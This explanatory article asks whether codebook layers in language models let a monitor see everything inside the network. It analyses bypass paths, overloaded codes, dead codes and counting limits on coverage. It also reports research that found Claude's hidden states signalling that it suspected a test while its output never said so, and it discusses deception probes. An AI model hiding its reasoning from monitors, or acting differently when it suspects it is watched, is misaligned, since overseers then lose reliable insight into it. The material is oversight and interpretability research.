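# Do discrete codebook layers show a monitor everything inside a neural network?

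## What a codebook layer is, and four meanings of "full coverage"

A codebook layer is a part of a neural network that replaces the network's internal vectors with entries from a finite list learned during training. Every entry has an index number, so each run of the network produces a log of the entries it used. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, built such layers into language models because a log of discrete entries is far easier to search than columns of decimal numbers. The layers also appeal as a tool for a monitor, meaning a person or program that watches an AI system for dangerous behaviour. If a layer can pass on only entries from a known list, a monitor might be able to read everything by reading those entries. Whether it can depends on where the layer sits in the network and on what "everything" means.

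### Why a monitor would read hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state or activation, for each position in the text, and later layers use this vector. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program and its activations to the program's variables. A line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what the variables stand for.

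A monitor could instead read the model's outputs, including the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, but outputs leave things out. For Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained one copy of the company's model Claude to turn a hidden state into a short text, and another copy to rebuild the hidden state from that text. The texts contained signs that Claude took the task for a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. In a separate test for destructive actions during coding, such signs appeared 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote that it suspected anything. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, say they cannot check these rates against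 the truth, since nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly. But the rate drops when they rewrite a test to look more realistic, which is decent indirect support.

That method generates hundreds of tokens of text for each hidden state, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on hidden states to detect one property, needs much less compute. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested probes for deception on ten datasets. On one of them, the standard probe scored 0.374, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a probe aimed at lying under pressure scored 0.697. How well a probe works therefore depends on whether its maker guessed correctly what to look for. Codebooks could record every state with little compute, and nobody would have to decide in advance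 which states matter.

### The quantization rule

A codebook layer performs vector quantization, which means it replaces a continuous vector with the most similar vector from a list. The list is called the codebook, and each vector on it is a code. For example, imagine that hidden states have only two numbers and the codebook has three codes, with code 1 at (4, 0), code 2 at (0, 4) and code 3 at (−3, −3). The hidden state (3, 1) is about 1.4 units from code 1, 4.2 from code 2 and 7.2 from code 3, so the layer logs "1" and outputs (4, 0). The hidden state (3, 2) is also nearest to code 1, so it becomes (4, 0) as well. The three codes divide the plane into three regions, and the layer gives every point in a region the same output.

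The idea entered deep learning mainly through the VQ-VAE, a model trained to compress images, sound and video (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017, *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*). One network encodes the input, the nearest codes replace the encoder's output, and a second network has to rebuild the input from those codes.

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, carried quantization over to the hidden layers of language models and changed the rule in two respects. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. They also keep several codes at once. For an activation *a* and a codebook of C codes c₁ to c_C, the layer computes

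sim(a, cᵢ) = (a · cᵢ) / (|a| |cᵢ|)

for every code, picks the k codes with the highest values, and passes on the plain sum of those k codes in place of *a*.

In the small example with k = 2, the state (3, 1) has a similarity of 0.95 with code 1, 0.32 with code 2 and −0.89 with code 3, so the layer adds codes 1 and 2 and passes on (4, 4). Similarity determines which codes are selected but not how much each one counts, so code 2 is added at full strength even though it barely resembles the state. The output also doesn't show which of the two codes was more similar to the state. The state (1, 3) selects the same pair and also produces (4, 4), although with k = 1 the two states would have received different codes.

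Three codes are far too few for real use. Tamkin and colleagues gave each codebook 10,000 codes by default and usually kept k below 1% of C. They placed codebooks on attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and on MLP blocks, which process each position on its own. Their largest model had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. A codebook on every head makes 384 codebooks, so at k = 8 the log grows by 3,072 entries for each token.

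### The case for codebooks: no weak activations

The best argument for this design comes from a failure in an earlier one. Elhage and colleagues changed the arithmetic of the MLP blocks so that large values would suppress small ones. They hoped each neuron would then respond to one recognisable thing, and to a fair extent this worked. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%. But the change hurt performance until they added a step that rescales the output, and this step appeared to bring back much of what the first had suppressed. In an informal, unblinded check, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After rescaling, unrelated examples were much more common among the weak activations. The researchers worried that someone who looked only at the strong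 activations would miss features the model needed, which could "create a false sense that one understands all the features".

Tamkin and colleagues see the same danger in sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that describes a hidden state as a weighted sum of many learned directions. Training pushes most of the weights towards zero without forcing them to be exactly zero, so the small ones may carry hidden information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that the features these tools find can have unpredictable gaps in coverage. In a codebook layer, codes are either on or off, and those that are off contribute exactly zero, so, as Tamkin and colleagues put it, "the network cannot smuggle information through them". On the Stanford AI Lab blog, they go further and say that the codebook specifies "all the states a network's layer can be in".

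This is true of the output of a single codebook, which is a sum of k vectors from the list and nothing else. We learn less from it about how the network uses those vectors. Tamkin and colleagues raise the possibility that a combination of codes carries a meaning that none of the codes has alone. They think the simple selection rule makes elaborate schemes of this sort difficult, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also acknowledge the reverse problem, where one code represents several features, and report finding cases of it. So the design prevents information from being hidden in weak activations, but it could still be hidden in either of these two ways.

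### Built-in and attached codebooks

All of this assumes a built-in codebook, which sits inside the running network and passes its codes to later layers. Much of the recent work instead uses an attached codebook, which sits beside a frozen network, one whose parameters no longer change. That network keeps using its original vectors rather than the codes.

```
Built-in:   input → earlier layers → hidden state → CODES → later layers → output


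↓


record

Attached:   input → earlier layers → hidden state → later layers → output


↓


CODES → record
```

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) is a current example of the attached kind. The method takes hidden states from the last layer of a frozen language model, assigns each one to its nearest code, and trains a decoder to rebuild the original state from that code. The rebuilt state is used only to train the codebook, and the language model never receives it. In a related system, described in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the decoder is trained to predict a higher layer from the codes of a lower one. The main version of that decoder also has access to the lower layer's unquantized states, so a good prediction would not prove that the codes had captured the information that mattered.

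The two-number example shows the difference between a built-in and an attached codebook. Suppose the model is in state (3, 1) during an ordinary task and in state (3, 2) when the task looks like a test. With k = 1, both states get code 1. If the codebook is built in, later layers receive (4, 0) either way and cannot react to the difference, unless information about it reaches them by another path. If the codebook is attached, the log shows code 1 both times, but the network continues with the original (3, 1) or (3, 2) and may behave quite differently in the two cases.

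A built-in codebook therefore supports the causal claim that these codes are what the later layers had to work with, while an attached codebook supports the descriptive claim that the hidden state was closer to this code than to any other. But built-in codebooks also have drawbacks for oversight. Fitting one means retraining the model, so, as Tamkin and colleagues point out, the researcher interprets a new network and not the original. An attached codebook describes the model people actually use. The retrained network is also usually somewhat worse. Their 410-million-parameter model predicted the next token correctly 50.5% of the time without codebooks and 46.7% with codebooks on its attention heads, level with an ordinary model of 160 million parameters.

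### Four senses of coverage

"The codebook covers everything" can mean at least four things, and they come apart in practice.

| Sense | What it requires | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment coverage | Every hidden state receives some code. | Nothing |
| Path coverage | Everything that influences the output passes through the recorded codes or the known input. | A bypass, meaning a path by which information reaches the output without passing through the codes |
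| Separation coverage | States that lead to relevantly different behaviour receive different codes. | An overloaded code, meaning one assigned to states that differ in a way the monitor needs to know about |
| Meaning coverage | The monitor has a correct, tested interpretation for every code in use. | A code that nobody has reviewed, or that reviewers have misread |

Assignment coverage is trivially true because a finite set of distances always has a smallest one, so every vector has a nearest code (a fixed rule can break ties). In the three-code example, the hidden state (40, 39) is far from every code. It lies 53.1 units from code 1 and slightly farther from code 2, but the layer still logs "1", just as it did for (3, 1).

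Engineers who use codebooks to detect anomalies depend on this. *VQ-VAD* (2026) describes a system that learns its codebook only from videos of people moving normally. Abnormal movement still gets the nearest available codes, but the decoder rebuilds it badly, and the system raises an alarm when the rebuilding error crosses a threshold. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), on monitoring arc welding, similarly uses the distance between a vector and its code, which grows in regions where the codebook has few codes. A list of code indices contains neither number, so a monitor meant to detect unfamiliar states would have to log the distance, or the similarity, next to the code.

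Path coverage is harder to establish. Tamkin and colleagues used a transformer, which keeps a running total, called the residual stream, at each position in the text. Every attention head and MLP block reads this total and adds its output to it. Tamkin and colleagues quantize the additions but not the total, because deep networks are hard to train without it. Which information goes unrecorded therefore depends on which additions have codebooks. Attention heads are the only route by which information from earlier tokens reaches the current position. If only the MLP blocks had codebooks, the heads' raw output would bypass them and go straight into the total.

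In the two language models that Tamkin and colleagues chose for analysis, every attention head has a codebook and the MLP blocks have none. The MLP blocks add raw vectors, which is a milder form of the same fault. An MLP block works on a single position, so whatever it adds follows from the current token and the codes already recorded from the heads. The record therefore omits a step of the computation but no source of information.

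In such a model, two positions with the same token and the same codes in all 384 codebooks must therefore lead to the same prediction. In that limited sense, path coverage implies separation. However, a monitor is unlikely to compare complete records of 3,072 entries. It will more likely raise an alarm when particular codes appear, and a particular code may be overloaded even when the complete record is not, because codes elsewhere in the network carry the distinction. If the model has a bypass or the codebook is an attached one, two states that lead to different behaviour may share even the complete record.

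Meaning coverage depends on people, or on the tools they use to label codes. They usually collect passages in which a code appears, guess what the passages have in common, and then switch the code on artificially to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. With 10,000 codes in each of 384 codebooks, there could be up to 3.84 million codes to label. Guesses can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In a small model that Tamkin and colleagues trained on children's stories, a code for fighting might appear on the word "the" and not on the word "quarrel" beside it, so a reviewer who saw few examples could easily mistake it for a code for grammatical articles. Tamkin and colleagues found no comprehensible interpretation for many codes in their larger model.

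The table omits two other well-known codebook faults, dead codes and codebook collapse. A dead code is one that isn't assigned to any state in a given dataset. Łańcucki, Marxer and colleagues (2020) observe in *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models* that codes tend to die because training adjusts only the codes that are selected. In codebook collapse, a small fraction of the codes receives nearly all the assignments. Neither fault leaves a hidden state without a code or creates a path around the layer, so they threaten coverage only indirectly, through their effect on the codes that remain in use.

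## What counting arguments can and cannot establish

Some facts about a codebook layer can be established without experiment because they follow from the number of codes and where the codebooks sit, whatever the network learned in training. That is attractive for oversight, where the worry is that training has produced something nobody expected. Tracing connections can settle whether every path through the network passes through a codebook. Counting can show that a codebook must give some different states the same code, but not whether this does any harm.

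### The capacity of one codebook

Tamkin and colleagues treat a codebook as a communication channel and calculate its capacity, meaning the largest number of bits it can pass on for each token. The order of the k selected codes makes no difference to their sum, so the number of possible selections is "C choose k", and

capacity = ⌈log₂ (C choose k)⌉ bits,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With three codes and k = 2, as in the earlier example, the possible selections are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. One bit can distinguish only two options, so three options need two bits. The published values for a codebook of 10,000 codes are much smaller than those for ordinary vectors:

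| What the layer passes on | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1 code out of 10,000 | 14 |
| 8 codes out of 10,000 | 91 |
| 100 codes out of 10,000 | 804 |
| 1,024 numbers at 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each | 16,384 |

Comparing 91 bits with 16,384 bits overstates the compression in the k = 8 language model. Each codebook encodes the output of a single attention head, and the 16 heads in a layer split the 1,024 numbers equally. One head therefore outputs 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits at 16-bit precision, and the codebook compresses these about 11-fold rather than 180-fold.

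The capacity is also only an upper limit, which a codebook reaches when all selections occur equally often. If only 100 of the 10,000 codes ever appear, a codebook with k = 1 carries at most 7 bits instead of 14.

The ceiling still guarantees that no head in this model can pass more than 91 bits per token to later layers, even if training rewarded it for hiding information. But the distinctions a monitor needs to detect often take very few bits. Whether the model classifies a task as a test, for example, fits into a single bit, and any codebook with more than one code has enough capacity to carry it.

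### The count for a whole network

Tamkin and colleagues give capacities only for single codebooks. Their 24-layer model has 384 codebooks, each holding at most 91 bits per token, so all the codebooks together can hold at most 384 × 91 = 34,944 bits per token.

Each codebook is a tight bottleneck, but together they produce a large record. At 34,944 bits per token, it is more than twice the size of an ordinary hidden state of 1,024 numbers at 16-bit precision. For a passage of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, the record could take up about 4.5 megabytes, while the passage itself is a few kilobytes of text.

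### Why codebooks on every head give path coverage

The previous section stated that the current token and the codes at its position determine the model's prediction when every attention head has a codebook. The proof follows the residual stream up through the layers. The stream is a running total that starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). Without attention heads, the model could predict the next token only from the current one.

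Take one position in a text and call its residual stream x.

1. Before the first layer, x is the embedding of the current token, so the token determines it.
2. Each head in the first layer gathers information from this position and earlier ones into a raw vector. The codebook replaces that vector with a sum of eight codes, and the model multiplies the sum by a fixed matrix and adds it to x. Anyone who has the eight index numbers can calculate exactly what the head added.
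3. The MLP block adds a raw vector that depends only on x at this position, so the token and the codes determine this addition too.
4. After the first layer, then, the token and the first layer's codes determine x. The same reasoning applies to the second layer, and so on up to the twenty-fourth.
5. The model calculates its next-token probabilities from the final x at this position alone. The token and the 3,072 codes therefore fix those probabilities.

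Some transformers also add a vector for the position number to the embedding, so in those models the number is part of the known input. The heads' attention weights, which set how much each earlier position contributes, are continuous and don't appear in the log. The argument still holds because the weights affect x only through the head's output, and the codebook comes after that output.

The result covers one prediction at a time. When the model moves on to the next token, its attention heads read from all the earlier positions. Two passages with the same token and the same codes at the current position may have different codes further back, so the model's predictions for them can diverge one token later. To cover everything the model writes next, a monitor needs the codes from every position.

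### How a bypass breaks the argument

Step 2 fails if only the MLP blocks have codebooks. Tamkin and colleagues also trained models of this kind, including one that splits the output of each MLP block into 16 pieces and gives each piece its own codebook with k = 64. This model also has 384 codebooks, and its log contains 24,576 entries per token, eight times as many as the attention model's. If two passages end in the same word and a head copies a different name from earlier in each, the name can travel from the head to the output without going through any MLP block. The two passages could then have identical codes but different predictions. This log therefore lacks path coverage, even though it is larger than the attention model's log, which has it.

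Putting codebooks on a single layer fails for a similar reason. Whatever the heads in other layers wrote into the residual stream bypasses the codebooks. Even a bypass as narrow as a single 16-bit number can take up to 65,536 values, more than the 10,000 that a codebook with k = 1 can express.

A codebook can sit inside every attention layer without giving path coverage. *Transformer-VQ* (Lingle, 2023) describes such a model, built to reduce the compute needed to process long texts. An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and the match determines how much of that earlier position's "value" the head collects. The model quantizes only the keys, so the values, which hold the content that the head moves, stay continuous. A log of the model's codes would therefore show something about how positions were addressed but very little about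 the content moved between them.

The same problem comes up with models that reason in text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose measuring the longest chain of computation a model can run without passing through a readable step. If a model writes readable tokens but also carries a continuous vector from one step to the next, they count the chain that runs through the vector, and the tokens do not change the count.

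A reviewer can decide all these cases from the network's wiring diagram by listing every connection that brings information from elsewhere to the current position and checking that each ends in a codebook. Path coverage is therefore the easiest non-trivial coverage claim to verify, provided the developer discloses the architecture.

### More states than codes

Counting gives a less favourable result for separation coverage. If there are more states than possible outputs, the pigeonhole principle guarantees that at least two states share an output, however the network is trained.

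Ordinary transformers don't face this limit in the same way. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, under standard assumptions about the architecture and its training, different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token with probability one. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. Their proof requires the network's operations to be smooth, and they list quantization among the deliberate design choices that can create collisions.

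With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ possible six-token texts. A codebook with C = 10,000 codes, of which k = 8 are selected at a time, has about 2.5 × 10²⁷ possible selections. So by the sixth token, some different texts must share all eight codes on any given head.

The same arithmetic does not show that any two texts of 1,024 tokens must share a complete record. A text of that length from that vocabulary contains at most about 16,000 bits, and the codes at its last position can hold 34,944. Two texts might still share a complete record, since a network need not use all its capacity, but only an experiment could show that.

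A monitor that looks for individual codes cannot avoid merging different states, and it also depends on that merging. If every state had its own code, each code would appear only once and a reviewer would have nothing to compare. A code for football is useful because it appears in many states that differ in other ways. Whether merging hides something important depends on which differences the code ignores.

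### When merging is harmless

Checking whether the merged states lead to the same next-token prediction is a natural test but too weak, as a small example shows. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-state process that emits a 0, a 1 and a random digit in a repeating cycle. A reader who starts at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle the process is.

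Suppose the reader has seen 01. The 0 must be the fixed 0, because a random digit is always followed by a 0. The 1 is therefore the fixed 1, and the next two digits are a random digit and a 0. Now suppose the reader has seen 10 instead. Two cases are equally likely. If the 1 was fixed and the 0 random, the next two digits are 0 and 1. If the 1 was random and the 0 fixed, they are 1 and a random digit.

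| Digits seen so far | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three situations give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the digit after it. If a codebook gives them one code, the next prediction is just as accurate. Suppose, though, that a 0 in the second position stands for a harmful command. That 0 is certain after 01 and has a one-in-four chance after 10, but a monitor that reads only the shared code cannot distinguish the two cases. The network's later predictions may be unaffected, because at the next position its heads can look back at the digits and work out the difference again. Merging can therefore deprive the monitor of an early warning without reducing the model's accuracy, and in that case training on next-token prediction puts little pressure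 against it.

Merging is harmless only if the states agree on all later behaviour. Automata theory made this idea exact in the 1950s. An automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that reads a text symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. Two beginnings of a text are equivalent if every continuation is acceptable after both or after neither. The smallest automaton for a set of texts has exactly one state for each class of equivalent beginnings. This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) set out in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. A machine with fewer states must merge two classes, so it will give the wrong answer on some continuation.

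The digit process is random, so the theorem does not apply to it literally, but the same reasoning works with the probabilities of continuations. A reader of this process can be in seven distinct states of knowledge, which give only five different predictions for the next digit. Five codes would therefore be enough to predict the next digit as well as possible, but preserving everything that matters later takes seven. The pigeonhole argument counts hidden states, whereas the number of codes needed depends on how many kinds of later behaviour there are, which may be far fewer. Nobody knows how many kinds there are for a language model, so we can learn very little about harm by comparing C with the number of possible hidden states.

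### How far agreement on the next token can mislead

In Vafa and colleagues' version of the game Connect-4, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to play in a full column. Two boards can allow the same next moves even if one has more room left. For one such pair, the shortest sequence that distinguishes the boards is four moves long, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish them. A model that picks columns at random and has no information about the board would make a legal move in more than 99% of states if the board had 1,000 rows.

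Transformers trained to predict turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan showed a similar gap. One test used two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. A model trained on random routes scored 100% when the test compared only the next turn, but 50% when it compared longer continuations. This is direct evidence against using next-token agreement to certify that merged states are equivalent.

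In an experiment where they knew the true states, Tamkin and colleagues found that different states sometimes shared a code, and that those states tended to have similar next-token predictions. This suggests that merging states loses little information about the next token, but it leaves open whether other information is lost.

A distinction missing from one layer may survive in others. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process that emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. They tested how well the distances between the network's internal representations matched the distances between the states of knowledge an ideal reader would have. The match was close, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect), compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The internal representations therefore preserved distinctions that the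 next prediction did not need, but the researchers could recover them properly only by combining all layers, since the final layer had lost some. Their network had no codebooks, but the lesson probably carries over to networks that do, where two states that share a code in a late layer may still have different codes earlier on. A monitor that logs only the last few layers to save space would lose these distinctions.

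Testing merged states over longer continuations can show that they differ but cannot prove that they are equivalent. The number of continuations grows exponentially with their length, so Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 from the model for each comparison, and two states that agree on all 30 may still differ on another. In real language models, two states also hardly ever give exactly equal probabilities, so the tester has to choose a tolerance. The states then no longer divide cleanly into classes, because A can be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart. In practice, "harmless" has to mean harmless for a particular list of behaviours that someone has chosen.

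### Replaying a record without understanding it

Path coverage guarantees that the record is sufficient to reproduce the model's output. Given the current token and its 3,072 codes, anyone with a copy of the network can add up the codes, run the MLP blocks and get the same probabilities as the original model, without knowing what any code means. For a language model, running the network is the only known way to turn codes into behaviour. A lookup table would be impractical because a single head already has about 10²⁷ possible selections.

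A prompt is a complete record in the same sense, because the prompt and the network's parameters together determine the output probabilities. Yet nobody would say that having the prompt means understanding the model's reasoning. Codes are more useful to study because they occur partway through the computation and recur across texts, not because they are a complete record.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes each readable step in a computation as a snapshot of part of the computation's state, which is far from an explanation of the algorithm. Showing that the snapshot is readable at all requires a separate argument, and the paper suggests two ways to make one. The first is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that step alone. The second is to consider how the step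 was trained, since a step that learned to imitate human writing probably uses words in roughly their human sense.

Codes do badly by the second standard. Sheffield and colleagues turn that standard into a set of conditions. One is that virtually every symbol must have received its meaning either from pretraining on human-understandable material or from people who assigned it individually. They exclude methods that add new, abstract tokens to a model's vocabulary, even though such tokens are discrete, and they exclude symbols that training adjusts directly to suit later layers. A codebook's codes start without human meanings, and training adjusts them in this way. The conditions are meant as a rough standard to apply before training, so failing them does not prove that codes are unreadable. It does mean that the case for reading them has to come from testing, the first kind of evidence.

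Researchers have found a second map from internal states to behaviour in one setting. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a "Discrete Transformer" on small algorithmic tasks and converted the trained model into short Python programs. For a task about the parity of the last two digits, the extracted program correctly computes whether the two digits differ. A reader can check such a program without running the network.

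But the network is discrete mainly in its wiring, and its internal values can be continuous. Each head learns to copy one value from one position, and each small MLP unit normally reads only two values, so a search program can find a formula for the unit. The layers also store their results side by side instead of adding them together. These restrictions seem to be most of the reason the network is readable, and the codebook language models have none of them. For example, an MLP block in the 24-layer model reads all 1,024 numbers of the residual stream at once.

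## Training studies: why codes die and what that does to the rest

Counting the codes in a codebook treats them all as available, but a trained network may never use most of them. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, trained image compressors with codebooks of 16,384, 50,000 and 100,000 codes. With the standard training method, each compressor used only roughly 400 to 450 codes, and the one with the largest codebook rebuilt images no better than the one with the smallest. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) describes this problem, called codebook collapse, as longstanding and says it can be worse in large codebooks.

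Most research on dead codes concerns models that compress images or sound, where a code that never appears is wasted capacity. For a monitor, the problem is that dead codes can make the log less informative about the states that do occur, because of how codes are trained.

### How codes learn

In a VQ-VAE, let x be the input, z the encoder's output, c the nearest code and x̂ the decoder's reconstruction. Training reduces the sum of three terms:

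loss = |x − x̂|² + |sg(z) − c|² + β |z − sg(c)|²

Here sg ("stop gradient") marks a quantity that training holds fixed while adjusting the other. The first term, the reconstruction loss, measures how badly the decoder rebuilt the input. The second, the codebook loss, pulls the selected code towards the hidden state. The third, the commitment loss, pulls the hidden state towards the selected code, and β sets its strength.

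Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the loss changes when each number changes slightly. A quantizer blocks gradients because a slight change in z normally leaves the selected code the same, so the reconstruction loss doesn't change and the encoder would learn nothing from it. Van den Oord and colleagues got around this with the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient at the code and passes it to the encoder as though it were the gradient at z.

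The only code that appears in the loss is the selected one. With a step size η, it moves by

c ← c + η (z − c),

and every other code stays where it is. A common variant moves each code towards a running average of the states assigned to it, but a code without any states still doesn't move.

### How one shift produces two faults

A code can die when the encoder changes. In a simple example, each hidden state is a single number. Half of the inputs have the state 0 and half have the state 10, and codes at 0 and 10 represent them perfectly. Then the encoder changes, and the two groups of states move to 20 and 30. Both groups are now nearest to the code at 10, which moves towards them and settles at their average, 25. The code at 0 is 20 units from the nearer group, while the code at 25 is 5 units from each group. The layer never selects the code at 0 again, so training never moves it.

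The shift has left one code dead and another overloaded. The log still contains an entry for every input, but it is always the same entry. Deleting the dead code would change nothing. The monitor loses information because two groups of states now share the code at 25.

The outcome depends on how fast the states shift. If they had moved in steps of 4, and the codes had caught up after each step, each group would have stayed nearest to its own code throughout. A single step of more than 5 puts the first group closer to the second group's code.

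The shared code also gives the encoder the wrong gradient. Suppose the decoder would rebuild inputs from the first group best if it received 20, with a loss of (z − 20)². The encoder already outputs 20 for this group, and the slope of the loss there is zero, so training should not change that state. But the straight-through estimator uses the slope at the code, 25, where it is 10, so training pushes the state below 20. Fang and colleagues derive that, to a first approximation, the error in the gradient is at most the distance from state to code times the curvature of the loss, which here is 5 × 2 = 10.

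### Competing explanations of collapse

Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, call encoder drift the fundamental cause of dead codes. Every training step changes the encoder, which moves the hidden states of all inputs, but only the codes selected in that step can move with them. Minyoung Huh and colleagues observed early collapse of this kind in 2023 and proposed rescaling the whole codebook during training to keep it aligned with the hidden states.

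*NSVQ*, a later paper by the same group (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea more directly by multiplying the encoder's learning rate by factors from 0.1 to 10 and leaving the other settings alone. With a faster encoder, more states switched codes between checkpoints, and both the share of codes in use and image quality collapsed. The researchers then repeated the runs with a training method that also moves unselected codes and replaces dead ones. The hidden states still drifted more at higher learning rates, but code use and image quality barely changed. Because the researchers controlled the drift, this is better evidence than a correlation. It also suggests that drift does harm only when the codes cannot keep up with it.

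In another experiment, they showed that bad starting positions don't fully explain why codes die. They trained an ordinary autoencoder (an encoder and decoder with no codebook) and placed codes with k-means, an algorithm that puts each code at the average of the states nearest to it. They then resumed training with the codebook in place. The codes should have moved little if the encoder had stayed fixed, but it kept changing, and the share of codes in use fell.

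In *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the root cause of codes dying is that each code is updated separately. They placed ten codes at random in a plane with two targets that stayed still apart from slight noise, and only the two codes nearest to the targets moved. This shows that codes can go idle even when the targets don't drift, though ten codes are more than two targets need.

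Fang and colleagues produced dead codes without any training. They drew hidden states from one disc and codes from another. The states used 2% of the codes when the discs were far apart and all of the codes when the discs coincided.

These explanations are more compatible than the term "root cause" suggests. Codes go unused when they lie away from the states. Drift can cause this separation, and it persists because the codes are updated separately. In the one-dimensional example, the collapse would not have occurred if the encoder had stayed fixed or if both codes had moved with it.

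If this explanation is right, larger batches should also help, because more codes receive an update before the encoder changes again. Lu and colleagues found in *Beyond Stationarity* that a codebook of 64 codes reconstructed images better with larger batches. This supports the prediction only indirectly, because their curves show image quality rather than code use.

### Measuring how many codes are in use

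The simplest measure is the share of codes selected at least once. It ignores how often each code appears, so researchers usually add perplexity, the exponential of the entropy of the code frequencies:

perplexity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the fraction of selections that go to code i. If C codes appear equally often, the perplexity is C.

If four codes receive 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the selections, the share of codes in use is 100%. The entropy is 0.94 and the perplexity is 2.56, so the codebook is about as varied as one with two and a half equally common codes. In a more extreme example from Fang and colleagues, two codebooks each use all ten of their codes, but one has a perplexity of 10 and the other 1.02.

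A Lorenz curve, which economists use to show income inequality, gives the full distribution of code use. It sorts the codes from rarest to most common and plots their cumulative share of selections. In the four-code example, the rarest half of the codes accounts for 20% of selections and the rarest three quarters for 30%. Equal use would give a straight diagonal.

All these measures depend on the data. Zhu and colleagues count a code as used if it appears at least once when the model encodes the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Each image takes 256 codes, so one selection in 12.8 million is enough. Other images may bring other codes into use. When Fang and colleagues gave photographs of faces to models trained on ImageNet, one model's usage rose from 22.2% of its 16,384 codes to 33.2%, or about 1,800 more codes. A code that is dead during a monitor's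 testing may therefore first appear after deployment, before anyone has worked out what it means.

### Remedies that move the whole codebook

The best recent methods also update codes that were not selected. In *NSVQ*, Lu and colleagues pull these codes towards each hidden state, with a weight that shrinks quickly with distance, and replace codes that stay inactive. Once the commitment loss has not fallen for ten passes through the data, they freeze the encoder, which ends the drift, and let the codes and decoder settle.

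They tested the parts separately on ImageNet with 65,536 codes. They measured image quality by rFID, a distance between the statistics of original and rebuilt images, where lower is better. Without the extra pull or the replacement, 1.4% of the codes were in use and rFID was 3.74. The pull alone raised use to 99.1% and lowered rFID to 2.58. Adding replacement raised use to 100% and lowered rFID to 2.24, and the full schedule lowered rFID to 2.10.

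Fang and colleagues add a loss that compares the codes as a group with the hidden states as a group. In one dimension, the main version of this loss reduces to

√((difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²).

After the shift in the example, the codes at 0 and 10 have a mean of 5, and the states at 20 and 30 have a mean of 25. Both standard deviations are 5, so the loss is 20. Moving both codes up by 20 reduces the loss to zero and gives each group its own code again. This loss updates only the codes, so it doesn't distort the encoder. With it, 100% of the codes stayed in use, even in the codebook of 100,000.

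Zhu and colleagues' method, SimVQ, is older and simpler. It multiplies a fixed list of random vectors by one learned matrix to get the codes, so any update to the matrix moves the entire codebook. Their largest image model used all 262,144 of its codes, and a speech model with a codebook of the same size used 95.6% on the cleaner of two test sets.

A shared matrix also limits where the codes can go. Lu and colleagues point out in *Beyond Stationarity* that if each code is a single number, the matrix is a single multiplier. It can turn codes 1 and 2 into 20 and 40 or 15 and 30, but never into 20 and 30. They replaced the matrix with a small transformer and compared the two on images of faces. With three numbers per code and 8,912 codes, rFID was 21.69 for the matrix (SimVQ) and 17.35 for the transformer, although both methods used every code. With 64 numbers per code, the scores were closer,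 at 14.37 and 13.70.

### Moving averages, resets and better starting points

Earlier remedies kept the separate codes and tried to maintain them. Fang and colleagues compared several on ImageNet:

| Training method | Share in use, 16,384 codes | Perplexity | Share in use, 100,000 codes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.5% | 361 | 0.4% | 337 |
| Huh and colleagues' improved gradient | 6.5% | 890 | 0.9% | 731 |
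| Moving averages | 14.5% | 1,862 | 3.0% | 2,170 |
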